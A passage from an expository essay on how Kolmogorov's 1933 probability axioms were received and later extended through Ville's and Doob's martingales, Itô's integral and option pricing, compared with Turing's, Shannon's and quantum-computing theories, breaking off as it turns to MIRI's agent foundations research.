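For more than a decade, most mathematicians did little that required the 1933 axioms. Almost no one used the book's most original chapter, on conditional probability. In 1945, one could fairly have said that Kolmogorov had tidied up the subject.

### A slow start

Feller praised the book in 1934. The American mathematician Henry Rietz was more cautious, calling it "an important contribution directed towards securing a more logical development" of the theory. Two other German reviewers were neutral. They compared the axioms with a rival system by Erhard Tornier, which stayed closer to frequencies and did not require countable additivity. A few people used the axioms at once, including Doob, who tried in 1934 to make Fisher's method of maximum likelihood rigorous with them. But Mark Kac, then a student of Steinhaus, later recalled that the book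 had seemed "awesomely abstract". Lévy wrote in his eighties that he had realised what a chance he had lost when he received the book. Shafer and Vovk distrust this memory, because Lévy was slow to mention the book in the 1930s and never used its axioms in his own research.

Most of the world's leading probabilists met in Geneva in October 1937. The session on foundations was mainly about von Mises's Kollektivs, which Feller, Fréchet, Lévy and others rejected as a basis for the theory. Feller said that Kolmogorov's axioms were already the starting point for most modern theoretical research. But the statistician Jerzy Neyman began his contribution by presenting a modernised classical theory without mentioning Kolmogorov, and the French generally kept De Moivre's multiplication rule as an axiom. Nobody, including Feller, mentioned Kolmogorov's new definition of conditional probability.

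The Swedish statistician Harald Cramér was the first textbook author to adopt the axioms, in books of 1937 and 1946, but he used none of the novelties. He didn't need infinite-dimensional spaces because he didn't need the strong laws. He left conditional probability out of the first book and treated it in the old way in the second.

The axioms became dominant only after the Second World War. Boris Gnedenko's Russian textbook and the English translation of Kolmogorov's 1933 book appeared in 1950. According to *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009), almost all mathematical work on probability and statistics used Kolmogorov's framework by the 1950s. France was slower to adopt it because the influential Bourbaki group thought measure on abstract sets was neither algebraic nor topological enough to be good mathematics.

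### Ville's gambler

The dispute over Kollektivs produced one of the most useful ideas in later probability theory. Von Mises had not shown that any Kollektiv exists. Abraham Wald proved that Kollektivs exist if we fix a countable list of rules for selecting tosses.

With the single rule "select every toss that follows a head", his construction divides the tosses into those the rule selects and those it doesn't, and makes each group alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. The first toss follows nothing, so the rule doesn't select it, and it is heads. The second and third both follow a head, so they are heads and then tails. The fourth follows a tail, so it belongs to the same group as the first and is tails. The sequence continues as HHTTHHTT…, and the selected tosses are H, T, H, T…. Anyone who bets on heads after every head therefore wins half the time. A longer list of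 rules requires more groups, but each group still alternates.

Jean Ville, a young French mathematician who attended the same seminar, found a weakness in Kollektivs. In Wald's sequences heads never fall behind tails, because every group starts with a head. But if we toss a fair coin forever, the lead switches between heads and tails infinitely often with probability 1. Ville proved that adding more rules can't fix this, because for any countable list of rules there is a Kollektiv in which the frequency of heads approaches 1/2 from one side only.

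A gambler who knew that heads would never fall behind tails could get rich at even odds. With part of his money he bets one coin on heads at every toss, so his gain always equals the lead of heads over tails and has no upper limit if the lead has none. If the lead has an upper limit, there must be some value that it keeps returning to and eventually never falls below. From then on, the toss after each return must be a head. The gambler doesn't know this value or when the pattern begins, but he can divide the rest of his money among all the possible combinations of value and starting time, half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on. From each starting time, he bets all of that portion on heads whenever the lead has the corresponding value, and one of the portions will double again and again.

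If the gambler could only choose which tosses to bet on, he would still win half of his bets in the long run. Von Mises's condition concerns only this share, and the gambler can make a large profit while it stays close to half. If heads lead by 1,000 after a million tosses, their share is just 0.5005. Ville therefore let the gambler vary his stakes as well, and counted his total capital. Any selection rule that shows that a sequence is not random can be turned into a winning strategy, as Bienvenu and Shen (2009) explain in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, so Ville's method can detect every non-random sequence that selection rules can. If 60 per cent of the selected tosses are heads, for instance, a gambler who stakes a fifth of his capital on heads each time will increase it by about 2 per cent per bet on average.

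Wald complained in Geneva that critics had first said Kollektivs excluded too many sequences and now said they excluded too few. He also asked why every prediction about the long run should matter as much as the convergence of frequencies. Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem but saw no reason to change his theory. Wald and von Mises had a point for most practical purposes, since nobody observes an endless sequence. But Ville had found predictions that hold with probability 1 in the classical theory and that no version of Kollektivs based on selection could guarantee.

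### Martingales

Ville called the gambler's capital in a fair game a martingale, a word that gamblers had long used for a betting system. If m(x) is the capital after a sequence of tosses x, then

m(x) = ½ m(x followed by heads) + ½ m(x followed by tails)

Suppose a gambler has 8 coins and bets 4 on heads. After the toss he has 12 or 4. If he has 12, he bets 6 on heads, and if he has 4, he bets 1. After two tosses he has 18, 6, 5 or 3 coins, with equal probability, and the average is still 8. Any other stakes would give the same average.

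So a gambler who never borrows is unlikely to get rich. Suppose he starts with 8 coins and stops if he reaches at least 80. His average capital after any fixed number of tosses is 8, so the probability that he has reached 80 by then is at most 1/10. By countable additivity, the probability that he ever reaches 80 is also at most 1/10. The same argument shows that the probability that his capital grows without limit is 0.

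Ville also proved a converse, that for every event of probability 0 in endless coin tossing, a gambler has a strategy that never requires borrowing and makes his capital grow without limit if the event happens. In a simpler, finite case, three tosses all agree with probability 1/4, and a gambler can multiply his money by 4 if they do. He waits for the first toss, bets everything that the second will match it, and then bets everything that the third will match too.

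*Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville (May 1955)* (Ville, 2009) describes a proof of the strong law along these lines. After n tosses with r heads, the gambler puts a fraction (r + 1)/(n + 2) of his capital on heads and the rest on tails. For a fair coin, one starting coin becomes

2ⁿ r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!

After 100 tosses, the gambler has only about 0.12 coins left if 50 were heads, but about 427 if 70 were. If the share of heads keeps straying from 1/2 by more than a fixed margin, his capital has no upper limit. That can happen only with probability 0, so the share must tend to 1/2 with probability 1.

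Hardly anyone understood Ville at first. Fréchet explained Ville's idea cryptically in Geneva. He also made Ville add more analysis to his thesis, which delayed it until March 1939. Von Mises admitted he didn't understand the theory, and Lévy wrote in 1964 that he had never quite understood Ville's definition. Ville's work reached later probability theory only through Doob, who reviewed Ville's book in 1939 and gave him full credit.

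Doob gave martingales a general definition. A sequence of random variables X₁, X₂, … is a martingale if

E(Xₙ₊₁ | everything known at step n) = Xₙ

With coins, we can check this by averaging two numbers. If a price can take any value in a range, each exact history usually has probability 0, so the definition requires Kolmogorov's general conditional expectation. This part of his book, which nobody knew how to use in 1937, became the basis of one of probability theory's main tools.

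The new tool also simplified old problems. Suppose a gambler with 3 coins bets one coin at a time, at even odds, until he has 10 or none. By Doob's stopping theorem, his average capital at the end is still 3. If p is the probability that he reaches 10, then 10p = 3 and p is 0.3. *Methods and Conversations in (Post)Modern Thermodynamics* (2023) uses Doob's theorem to solve this problem, known as the gambler's ruin, for use in physics. The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Its conclusion fails for a gambler with unlimited credit who first bets one coin, doubles his stake after each loss and stops at his first win, because he finishes one coin ahead with probability 1 even though every bet is fair.

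The same calculation gives the temperature of a metal rod. If one end of a 10-centimetre rod is at 0 degrees and the other at 100, the steady temperature 3 centimetres from the cold end is 30 degrees. The temperature at each point is the average of the temperatures at equal distances on either side, just as the gambler's chance of success is the average of his chances after a win and after a loss. Mathematicians call functions with this averaging property harmonic. *J. L. Doob (27 February 1910--7 June 2004)* (2009) describes how Doob used martingales to rederive results about harmonic functions, which had belonged to a different branch of mathematics.

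### Gaps in the 1933 system

The most serious gap in Kolmogorov's system concerned continuous time. The finite distributions that his consistency theorem starts from don't determine whether a path is continuous. Suppose one particle stays at 0 for an hour. A second particle also stays at 0, except at one random moment, when it is at 1. For any finite list of moments chosen in advance, the second particle is at 0 at all of them with probability 1. The two particles therefore have identical finite distributions, but only the first particle's path is continuous.

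Kolmogorov's 1933 book did not reproduce everything that specialists already accepted. They had known Wiener's result about the continuity of Brownian paths for ten years, but the general theory could not yet express it. On the space that Kolmogorov constructed, the set of continuous paths is not an event, so it has no probability.

Getoor (2009), in *J. L. Doob*, writes that there was hardly any theory of random processes in continuous time in the mid-1930s, and that Doob first addressed the problem in 1937. Doob eventually solved it by replacing the process with another one. At each fixed moment the two agree with probability 1, and the new process's behaviour on a countable set of moments determines its behaviour in between. For the second particle, the replacement stays at 0. Questions about uncountably many moments then become questions about countably many, which the axioms can handle.

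Erik Sparre Andersen and Børge Jessen showed in 1948 that the consistency theorem also fails for some sets of outcomes. A counterexample of this kind uses a shrinking sequence of sets of numbers, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, with no number common to all of them. The sets are too irregular to have a length in Lebesgue's sense, yet none can be covered by intervals of total length less than 1. Suppose the first quantity must lie in A₁, the second in A₂ and so on, and all the quantities must be equal. For the first n quantities, we can meet this requirement by choosing one number at random from Aₙ. We can't meet it for the whole infinite sequence, because no number belongs to every set.

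Conditional probabilities have a similar problem, which mathematicians discussed widely after Jean Dieudonné gave an example in 1948. Suppose we choose a number at random between 0 and 1, and we add to the events an irregular set N that takes up exactly half the probability of every interval. If we learn the exact number, Kolmogorov's definition makes the conditional probability of N equal to 1/2, because this gives the right average over every interval. But the number either belongs to N or doesn't, so the answer ought to be 0 or 1. Kolmogorov's definition treats one event at a time, and here the separate answers can't be combined into one probability distribution over all the events.

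Neither problem arises for real-valued quantities with the usual events, so neither affected anyone's calculations. Gnedenko and Kolmogorov in 1949, and the American statistician David Blackwell in 1956, excluded such cases by restricting the sets of outcomes or the probabilities on them. Shafer and Vovk still consider these restrictions an important caveat to the 1933 book, because Kolmogorov had presented a probability as simply a measure on an abstract set.

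Doob brought the repairs together in *Stochastic Processes* (1953). He gave satisfactory constructions for continuous time, conditions under which conditional probabilities behave properly, and a full theory of martingales. He also added the filtration, a growing family of sigma-algebras that records which events have been settled by each moment. If we toss a coin twice, four events are settled after the first toss (∅, {HH, HT}, {TH, TT} and Ω), and all sixteen are settled after the second. A gambler's stake on the second toss may depend only on the first four. Getoor quotes the French probabilist Paul-André Meyer's view that Doob's book began the modern era in the theory of random processes.

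### Itô's integral and the price of an option

In 1944 Kiyosi Itô showed how to calculate the total gain of someone who keeps changing his bet on a continuously moving random path, such as a Brownian path. If a trader holds H shares while the price changes by d, he gains H × d, and his total gain is the sum of these products. When he adjusts his holding continuously, the sum becomes an integral. Ordinary calculus can't define this integral, because a Brownian path has no definite speed.

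A coin-tossing price shows the difference. Suppose a price starts at 0 and moves by 1 at each step, and the trader always holds as many shares as the current price. (A negative price would mean a negative holding, in other words a bet on a fall.) If the price goes up, up, down and up, it takes the values 0, 1, 2, 1 and 2, so he gains 0, then 1, then −2, then 1. His total gain is 0. Ordinary calculus, applied to a smooth rise from 0 to 2, gives x²/2 = 2. The exact formula for the coin-tossing price after n steps is

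total gain = (x² − n)/2

where n comes from adding up the squares of the steps. On a smooth path, this sum of squares vanishes as the steps get smaller. On a standard Brownian path it tends to the elapsed time t, so Itô's integral gives (x² − t)/2.

Itô multiplied each change by the holding just before it, so that the trader can't use knowledge of the future. *Stochastic Integrals on Predictable Sets of Interval Type with Financial Applications* (2023) points out that integrals of this kind are again martingales, or a slight generalisation of them. So no trading rule can turn a fair price into a favourable game, except in cases like the gambler with unlimited credit. In the example, the average of x² after n steps is n, so the trader's average gain is 0.

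According to *A guide to Brownian motion and related stochastic processes* (2018), most mathematicians didn't appreciate Itô's construction until Henry McKean published a book about it 25 years later. Meyer and others extended Itô's integral from Brownian motion to semimartingales, which are roughly fair games with a drift added. Economists then found a major use for the extended theory, and *The Golden Age of the Mathematical Finance* (Corcuera, 2021) describes it as the mathematical basis for the main results of mathematical finance.

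A one-step example shows the main idea. A share costs 100 euros today and will cost either 120 or 90 tomorrow, and money earns no interest. An option to buy the share for 100 tomorrow will then be worth 20 or 0. A trader can reproduce this payoff by borrowing 60 euros and buying two thirds of a share. Tomorrow the holding will be worth 80 or 60, which leaves 20 or 0 after he repays the loan. The portfolio costs him 66.67 − 60 = 6.67 euros, so the option must also cost 6.67. At any other price, someone could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and make a riskless profit.

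The trader did not need to know how likely the share was to rise. But the share is a fair bet only if its probability q of rising satisfies 120q + 90(1 − q) = 100, which gives q = 1/3. With this probability, the option's expected payoff is 20/3, or 6.67 again. In general, an option's price is its expected payoff under probabilities that make the share price a martingale.

The two central theorems Corcuera discusses are about these probabilities. Roughly, a market offers no riskless profit if and only if such probabilities exist, and traders can reproduce every payoff if and only if there is only one set of them. If tomorrow's price could also stay at 100, a rise could have any probability between 0 and 1/3 in a fair bet, and the option could cost anything between 0 and 6.67.

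De Moivre could have checked these one-step calculations. In continuous time, three parts of the argument depend on the axioms and the theorems built on them:

- The model requires a countably additive probability on the set of whole price paths.
- The option's value before it expires is a conditional expectation, given a price history that usually has probability 0.
- To change from the real probabilities to the martingale ones, we use a density of one measure with respect to another, as in the Radon–Nikodym theorem. (If the share really rises with probability 1/2, the density is 2/3 for a rise and 4/3 for a fall.)

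Bachelier had priced options in 1900 without axioms, and somebody might have developed Itô's integral within Wiener's framework. But the two theorems compare all the probabilities that could make prices a fair bet, and they are hard even to state without a general definition of a probability. Here the axioms allowed people to do something new, although it took about forty years and required Doob's additions. The axioms did not guarantee that a model of prices would be realistic, so traders still had to compare its results with the market.

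### What the axioms left open

In 1963 Kolmogorov complained that his axioms had been so successful in pure mathematics that many mathematicians had lost interest in how probability theory can be applied. Cramér's 1946 textbook repeated Kolmogorov's two principles about experience, but Shafer and Vovk know of no other textbook that did. In a debate with von Mises, Doob left the meaning of probability statements to the people who use them. Kolmogorov thought that somebody had to check, in each case, whether an event has a definite probability at all. He published little about this, partly because philosophical writing about statistics was dangerous in the Soviet Union.

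Vovk and Shafer (2003) divide Kolmogorov's work on foundations into three stages: the axioms of 1933, a theory of frequencies in 1963, and from 1965 a theory of randomness based on computation. In the third stage, he measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million heads in a row have a very short program. But fewer than 1 in 1,000 sequences of a given length have a program more than 10 binary digits shorter than the sequence, since there are too few short programs. So if a sequence of tosses has a short program, we can reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, because we could have singled out that sequence in advance. Around 1970 Claus-Peter Schnorr revived Ville's gambler for the same purpose, and required that a computer be able to calculate the gambler's stakes.

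Others disagreed with Axiom VI. De Finetti defined a probability as the price at which a person would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. Suppose someone's price is 0.3 for each of two incompatible events and 0.7 for "one or the other". An opponent can sell him the combined bet and buy the two separate ones from him. The payoffs cancel, and he loses 0.1 whatever happens. This argument supports Axiom V, but it involves only a few bets at a time, so it gives no reason to accept Axiom VI. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from a person's preferences between actions, and his axioms also guarantee only finite additivity.

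Finite additivity allows the infinite lottery in which each ticket has probability 0, but this creates a problem. Suppose we draw two tickets separately and look at the first, which is number 7. Only seven tickets are numbered 7 or lower, and their total probability is 0, so we should be certain that the second ticket is higher. The same argument works for any number, and whichever ticket we look at first.

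The lottery is closely related to a puzzle about Kolmogorov's remark that an event of probability 0 may still occur in a long series of trials. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Vovk, 2026) shows that the remark conflicts with Axiom VI if the whole series has a probability of its own. By countable additivity, an event with probability 0 in each trial has probability 0 of ever occurring, even in an endless series. Under the first five axioms alone, such an event can still be certain to occur at some point, just as the lottery is certain to have a winner. The remark therefore fits the five axioms Kolmogorov had introduced before it, but not the sixth, which he added later.

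Shafer and Vovk's alternative starts from Ville's gambler instead of a measure. The probability of an event is the smallest amount a gambler needs to be sure of having at least 1 if the event happens, without ever going into debt. At even odds, he needs 1/4 for two heads in a row, because he can bet it all on the first toss and the resulting 1/2 on the second. For coin tossing this agrees with Kolmogorov's theory, but the definition also works when a market offers only a few bets and nobody has probabilities for anything else.

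*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) describes how Doob separated martingales from their origins in betting, and uses betting strategies for statistical estimation. In *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes*, Ruf, Larsson and colleagues (2023) extended Ville's theorem from a single probability to families of probabilities. Suppose a statistician wants to test the claim that a coin lands heads at most half the time, which allows any probability of heads up to 1/2. She can start with $1 and bet on heads at even odds, without borrowing. If the claim is true, the probability that she ever reaches $20 is at most 1/20, so she can look at the results after every toss and stop whenever she likes.

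## Were other theory-first successes consolidations too?

The 1933 axioms organised methods that people had used for centuries, and new methods followed later. Three other theories more plausibly came before practice: Alan Turing's theory of computation from 1936, Claude Shannon's theory of communication from 1948, and the theory of quantum computing, whose central results date mostly from 1994 to 1997. The same four questions apply to each.

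### Turing's human computer

In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person. Many thousands of people did this work for businesses, governments and research establishments, according to *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). They followed fixed rules with pencil and paper and needed no ingenuity. A second person could check a result by repeating the calculation.

Turing became interested in what these people could calculate because of a problem in logic. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that would decide whether any formula of first-order logic is provable. (First-order logic is a formal language for statements about all or some members of a collection, such as "for every number there is a larger one".) They called this the main problem of mathematical logic, and it is still known as the Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem".

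Logicians had already solved parts of the decision problem. If a formula only combines statements with "and", "or" and "not", we can test every combination of true and false. With three statements there are eight combinations. In 1915 Leopold Löwenheim solved the case of formulas that mention properties, such as "x is even", but no relations, such as "x is less than y". Hilbert expected someone to find a method for all of first-order logic. Anyone who found one could present it, and other logicians would recognise it as a method. But proving that no method exists required first defining what a method is.

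Turing seems to have met the problem in 1935, in a Cambridge lecture by the mathematician Max Newman, who later recalled comparing such a method to a machine. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936), he worked out a definition by examining what a human computer does:

1. The computer writes symbols in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book. One long strip of squares is enough, since nobody really needs the second dimension of the page.
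2. There are finitely many symbols. With infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart.
3. The computer can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. To see whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, we have to compare them digit by digit.
4. The computer has finitely many states of mind. The current state and the symbols in view determine the next step.
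5. Each step changes at most one symbol or moves the computer's attention a limited distance, and it may also change the state of mind.

Readers who disliked "states of mind" could replace them with something more tangible, a written note. A person doing a computation can stop at any moment, leave a note that explains how to continue, and come back later.

A machine with a tape can follow rules of this kind. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, with a blank square after each digit. In state 1 it prints 0, moves one square right and enters state 2. In state 2 it moves right again and enters state 3. In state 3 it prints 1, moves right and enters state 4. In state 4 it moves right and returns to state 1. The rules for any such machine are a finite text, so we can write them on a tape. Turing designed a universal machine that reads the rules of any other machine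 from its tape and carries them out.

Turing admitted that no argument could strictly prove that his definition covers everything people would naturally call computable, so he checked it against known cases. His machines can compute π (for instance from the series 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …)), e, and every real solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, such as √2. They can also compute the real zeros of the Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe the vibrations of a drum. The American logician Alonzo Church had just proposed a very different definition, based on repeated substitution in formulas, and Turing showed that the two are equivalent. Pascal and Fermat had gained confidence in the same way when their two methods gave the same shares.

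Once Turing had defined what a method is, he could prove that some methods don't exist. Suppose a machine D could tell, from the rules of any machine, whether that machine will go on printing digits forever. We could then build a machine H that goes through all possible machines and uses D to skip those that eventually stop printing. H prints the first digit printed by the first remaining machine, the second digit printed by the second, and so on. Since H always finds another digit to print, it must be one of the remaining machines, say the 50th. But H can only find its 50th digit by running itself until it prints that digit, so it gets stuck. This contradiction shows that D can't exist.

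Turing used this result to show that no machine can determine whether any given machine will ever print a 0. For each machine, he then constructed a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when the machine eventually prints a 0. A general method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore decide which machines print a 0. So Hilbert's problem has no solution, as Church had proved by other means a few months earlier.

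In his defence of agent foundations, Altair wrote that Turing was studying computation "so that we could actually build better computers". Two commenters doubted this, and Altair replied that he wasn't very confident about it. The commenters seem to be right. Turing named a logical problem in his paper's title, and the computer he analysed was a person. Newman wrote in a 1954 obituary that the universal machine's purpose was entirely theoretical, although Turing was already interested in building one.

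Historians still disagree about how much the 1936 article influenced the machines that engineers built later. *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (2014) separates the origins of computer science from those of computer technology. *The problem of developing a computing machine* defends the view that ideas from logic guided both Turing and John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer in America. Even if the article greatly influenced engineers, that would not mean Turing wrote it to improve machines.

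Turing wrote before electronic computers existed, but people were already doing calculations by hand on a large scale. Some of his formal tools were also familiar. Georg Cantor had used a similar argument about lists in the 19th century, and Kurt Gödel had coded formulas as numbers in 1931. Turing's machines were new, as was a definition of a method precise enough to prove that none exists for some problems.

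### Shannon's noisy channel

Shannon worked at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, so he had a large engineering practice around him. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), he wrote that new ways of sending signals that used more bandwidth to reduce the effects of noise had increased interest in a general theory. He found the basis for one in the work of two Bell engineers, citing Harry Nyquist's articles on telegraphy from 1924 and 1928 and Ralph Hartley's "Transmission of Information" (1928).

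Nyquist had studied how fast a telegraph line can carry messages. A line with four distinguishable strengths of current can send twice as much with each pulse as a line with two, because one pulse with four possible values can replace two pulses with two values each. Hartley generalised this to n symbols that can each take s values. There are sⁿ possible messages, and he measured the information by the logarithm, n log s. For example, ten on-off pulses give 1,024 possible messages, which is 10 bits with logarithms to base 2.

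Shannon took into account that some symbols are more frequent than others. If the possible symbols have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and successive symbols are independent, the average information per symbol is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

For two equally likely symbols, H is 1 bit, the same as Hartley's value. If one symbol occurs 11 per cent of the time and the other 89 per cent, H is only 0.5 bits, so we can compress a long message to about half its length.

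He also included noise. By his noisy-channel theorem, every noisy channel has a capacity. Suitable codes can make the probability of error as small as we like at any rate below the capacity, but no code can do so at a rate above it.

Suppose a line transmits zeros and ones and flips each of them independently with probability 0.11. The obvious remedy is to send each bit several times and take a majority vote. Sending it three times reduces the probability of error from 11 to 3.4 per cent, and getting below one in a million takes 25 times. Reducing errors further requires more repetitions, so the rate of transmission falls towards zero. But the capacity of this line is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a good code can achieve any level of reliability with slightly more than two transmitted bits for each bit of the message.

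The proof relies on Bernoulli's theorem, which implies that if we send 1,000 bits, the line will very probably flip about 110 of them. There are roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ ways to choose which ones, so each transmitted sequence has about 2⁵⁰⁰ likely received versions. Since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible received sequences, there is room for about 2⁵⁰⁰ messages whose likely versions hardly overlap, enough to carry 500 bits. To show that such an arrangement exists, Shannon picked codes at random and calculated their average probability of error. For long sequences and rates below the capacity, this average is very small, and at least one code must do as well as the average.

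An engineer who reasoned from the practice of repeating messages would have expected every improvement in reliability to lower the transmission rate. Hartley's formula gave no reason to expect otherwise, since it doesn't account for noise. The theorem guarantees that good codes exist but doesn't provide a practical one, so engineers didn't come close to the capacity of common channels until the 1990s.

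*Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) also connects Shannon's work with that of Nyquist and Hartley, and reports that Shannon thought he owed much of his basic philosophy to Wiener, who worked on the mathematics of random paths. Shannon's work looks a lot like Kolmogorov's. People in both fields had long been solving problems whose answers they could check, and each theory agreed with the earlier results it covered. But Shannon's most surprising theorem was in the original article, while the most useful consequences of Kolmogorov's axioms took decades to appear.

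### Quantum computing before quantum computers

Quantum computing is the strongest candidate for a theory that came before practice. David Deutsch described a universal quantum computer in 1985. Peter Shor found a fast quantum method for factoring large numbers in 1994, and Lov Grover found a fast quantum search method in 1996. Shor published the first quantum error-correcting code in 1995, and Andrew Steane published another in 1996. By 1997 several groups had proved versions of the threshold theorem, which explains how a large quantum computer could work despite faulty parts. At that time physicists could barely perform one logical operation on a trapped ion.

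These computers store information in qubits. Reading a qubit gives 0 or 1, so reading two gives one of four results. Before the reading, each result has an amplitude, a number that may be negative or complex, and the result's probability is the square of the amplitude's size.

Grover's method is simple enough to check by hand for four boxes, one of which contains a prize. Let the prize be in the third box, and start with an amplitude of 1/2 for every box, so that each has probability 1/4. One quantum lookup reverses the sign for the box with the prize:

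1/2, 1/2, −1/2, 1/2

The average of these numbers is 1/4. The next operation replaces each amplitude a by 2 × 1/4 − a, which gives

0, 0, 1, 0

A reading now gives the third box with certainty after a single lookup. With ordinary boxes, someone may have to open three. For a million boxes, Grover's method needs about 785 lookups, compared with an average of about half a million for an ordinary search.

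Nobody needed a quantum computer to check this calculation, because it uses the rules for amplitudes that physicists had been testing on atoms and light since the 1920s. The results of Shor's method are even easier to check, by multiplying the factors. Physicists ran Grover's search with four boxes on a two-qubit device in 1998.

### Adding parts to reduce errors

Before 1995 several physicists doubted that anyone could control the errors in a large quantum computer. As SciTechDaily's *Physicists Perform "Quantum Surgery" To Fix Errors While Computing* (2026) explains, we can't copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit can destroy the information we want to protect. Besides flips between 0 and 1, qubits can undergo phase flips, which reverse the sign between the parts of a quantum state and have no counterpart in ordinary computers.

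Ordinary error-correcting codes already solved part of the problem. Suppose three bits should all have the same value. If the first two differ but the last two agree, the first bit has probably flipped. We can tell this from the two comparisons without learning whether the original value was 0 or 1. Quantum codes use checks of this kind for bit flips and similar checks for phase flips. Steane built his seven-qubit code from a seven-bit code that Richard Hamming, another Bell Laboratories mathematician, had published in 1950.

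A bigger code can correct more errors, but it also has more parts that can fail, including the parts that carry out the checks. By the threshold theorem, larger codes help if each part fails with a probability p below some threshold p_th. For the codes in most current experiments, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the approximate relation

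error rate of the protected qubit ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here d is the code's distance. A code of distance 3 can correct any single error, one of distance 5 any two, and one of distance 7 any three. Each increase of d by 2 multiplies the protected qubit's error rate by p/p_th, so if p is a tenth of the threshold, each increase cuts the error rate to a tenth. When p is above the threshold, larger codes raise the error rate.

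The threshold depends on the code and the kind of noise. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) reports a threshold of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent in simulations of the surface code, a widely used design on a square grid. When parts failed with probability 0.5 per cent, a code of distance 17 had an error rate about 15 times lower than one of distance 3.

In 2025 Google's quantum team reported in *Nature* that a surface code on its Willow chips was below the threshold, and that each increase in distance roughly halved the error rate. In October 2026 Lavasani and colleagues, who work at the company Quantinuum, reported a much larger improvement in a preprint about Helios, a computer that uses charged barium atoms as qubits. They stored a protected qubit through 20 rounds of checks and then read it:

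- At distance 3 there were 178 failures in 15,840 runs, or about 550 errors per million rounds.
- At distance 5 there were 17 failures in 21,600 runs, or about 38 per million.
- At distance 7 there were 3 failures in 29,000 runs, or about 5 per million.

Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives about 772 errors per million rounds for Willow in comparable tests. On Helios, each increase in code distance reduced the error rate by a factor of about 12 on average. The rate at distance 7 is uncertain because it is based on only three failures, and Lavasani and colleagues give a range of roughly 3 to 9 per million. The results are still good evidence for the theorem because the error rate kept falling across three code sizes. At distance 7, the protected qubit took up 73 of the machine's 98 qubits, with 37 for data and 36 for checks.

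Storing a qubit is easier than computing with it. On Helios, random operations on a pair of protected qubits at distance 5 had an error rate of about 70 per million, close to twice the storage error rate for that distance. IBM (2026) announced in a July press release that it had run 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 protected qubits, with effective error rates ten times lower than those of the unprotected hardware. According to *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), getting from protected storage to protected computation still requires substantial work. Nobody has yet used Shor's method to factor numbers large enough for it to be useful.

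Experimenters needed almost thirty years to confirm that larger codes can reduce errors in the way the theory predicts. This is an impressive success for work that began before the machines existed. But the theorists started from quantum mechanics, which physicists had tested thoroughly, ordinary codes, which engineers already used, and Turing's theory of computation, which described what a general-purpose computer should be able to do. They were designing a new machine with rules they had good reason to trust, so much of their work was a consolidation, even though the algorithms and quantum codes were new.

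### No machine or no checkable cases

A theory can be "theory-first" because nobody has built the machine it describes, or because nobody has any cases to check it against. Turing's theory came before general-purpose electronic computers, and the theory of quantum computing came before useful quantum computers, so both were theory-first in the first sense. Shannon's theory was not, since telephones and telegraphs had been in use for decades, although the best codes came after his theory.

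Each of these theories could be checked against specific cases from the start. Turing could check his definition against π and other numbers people had long calculated, Shannon could compare his measure with Hartley's, and Grover could work out the search of four boxes on paper. The table compares the three theories with the 1933 axioms.

| | 1933 axioms | Turing, 1936 | Shannon, 1948 | Quantum computing, 1994–97 |
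|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people already check answers? | Yes, in games, insurance and statistics | Yes, in human computing and parts of logic | Yes, on telegraph and telephone lines | Partly, in quantum physics and ordinary coding |
| Did most of the formal parts exist? | Yes, though general conditional probability was new | Partly; the machines were new | Partly; the treatment of noise was new | Partly; the algorithms and quantum codes were new |
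| Did the theory reproduce accepted answers? | Mostly; continuous random paths needed later repairs | Yes, including π, e and Church's functions | Yes, including Hartley's measure | Yes, by using standard quantum mechanics |
| What became possible afterwards? | General martingale theory and modern option pricing | Proofs that no method exists, and a universal machine | Reliable transmission at rates close to capacity | Larger codes with fewer errors; fast factoring in principle |
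| Did it come before the machine? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did it come before any checkable cases? | No | No | No | No |

The difference matters because a theorist without a machine can still find mistakes if there are cases to check. If Turing's machines had been unable to compute π, he would have known his definition was too narrow. The cases also have to be varied enough to reveal the mistake, unlike the examples Broggi used for his axioms in 1907.

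These four theories are also a biased sample because people remember the theories that succeeded and forget most of the others, as a commenter on Altair's post pointed out. In the 17th century, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz did aim at questions with few checkable answers. He hoped to represent truths by numbers so that people could settle disputes in metaphysics and ethics by calculation, as they did in arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that there was never much progress towards this method, and two years before his death Leibniz was still writing that he might manage it if he were younger or had talented young men to help.

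## How does agent foundations try to extend the probability axioms?

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published a list of mathematical problems about AI systems smarter than people. Its authors, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, wanted exact definitions of what it means for such a system to predict, decide and reason well. Research in agent foundations looks for these definitions and for theorems about them. Four of the problems concern the design of a reliable agent:

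- **World-models:** Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction treats the world as a computer program that sends the agent one bit at a time. But a real agent is part of the world it is trying to predict, so it needs a different set of possible worlds.
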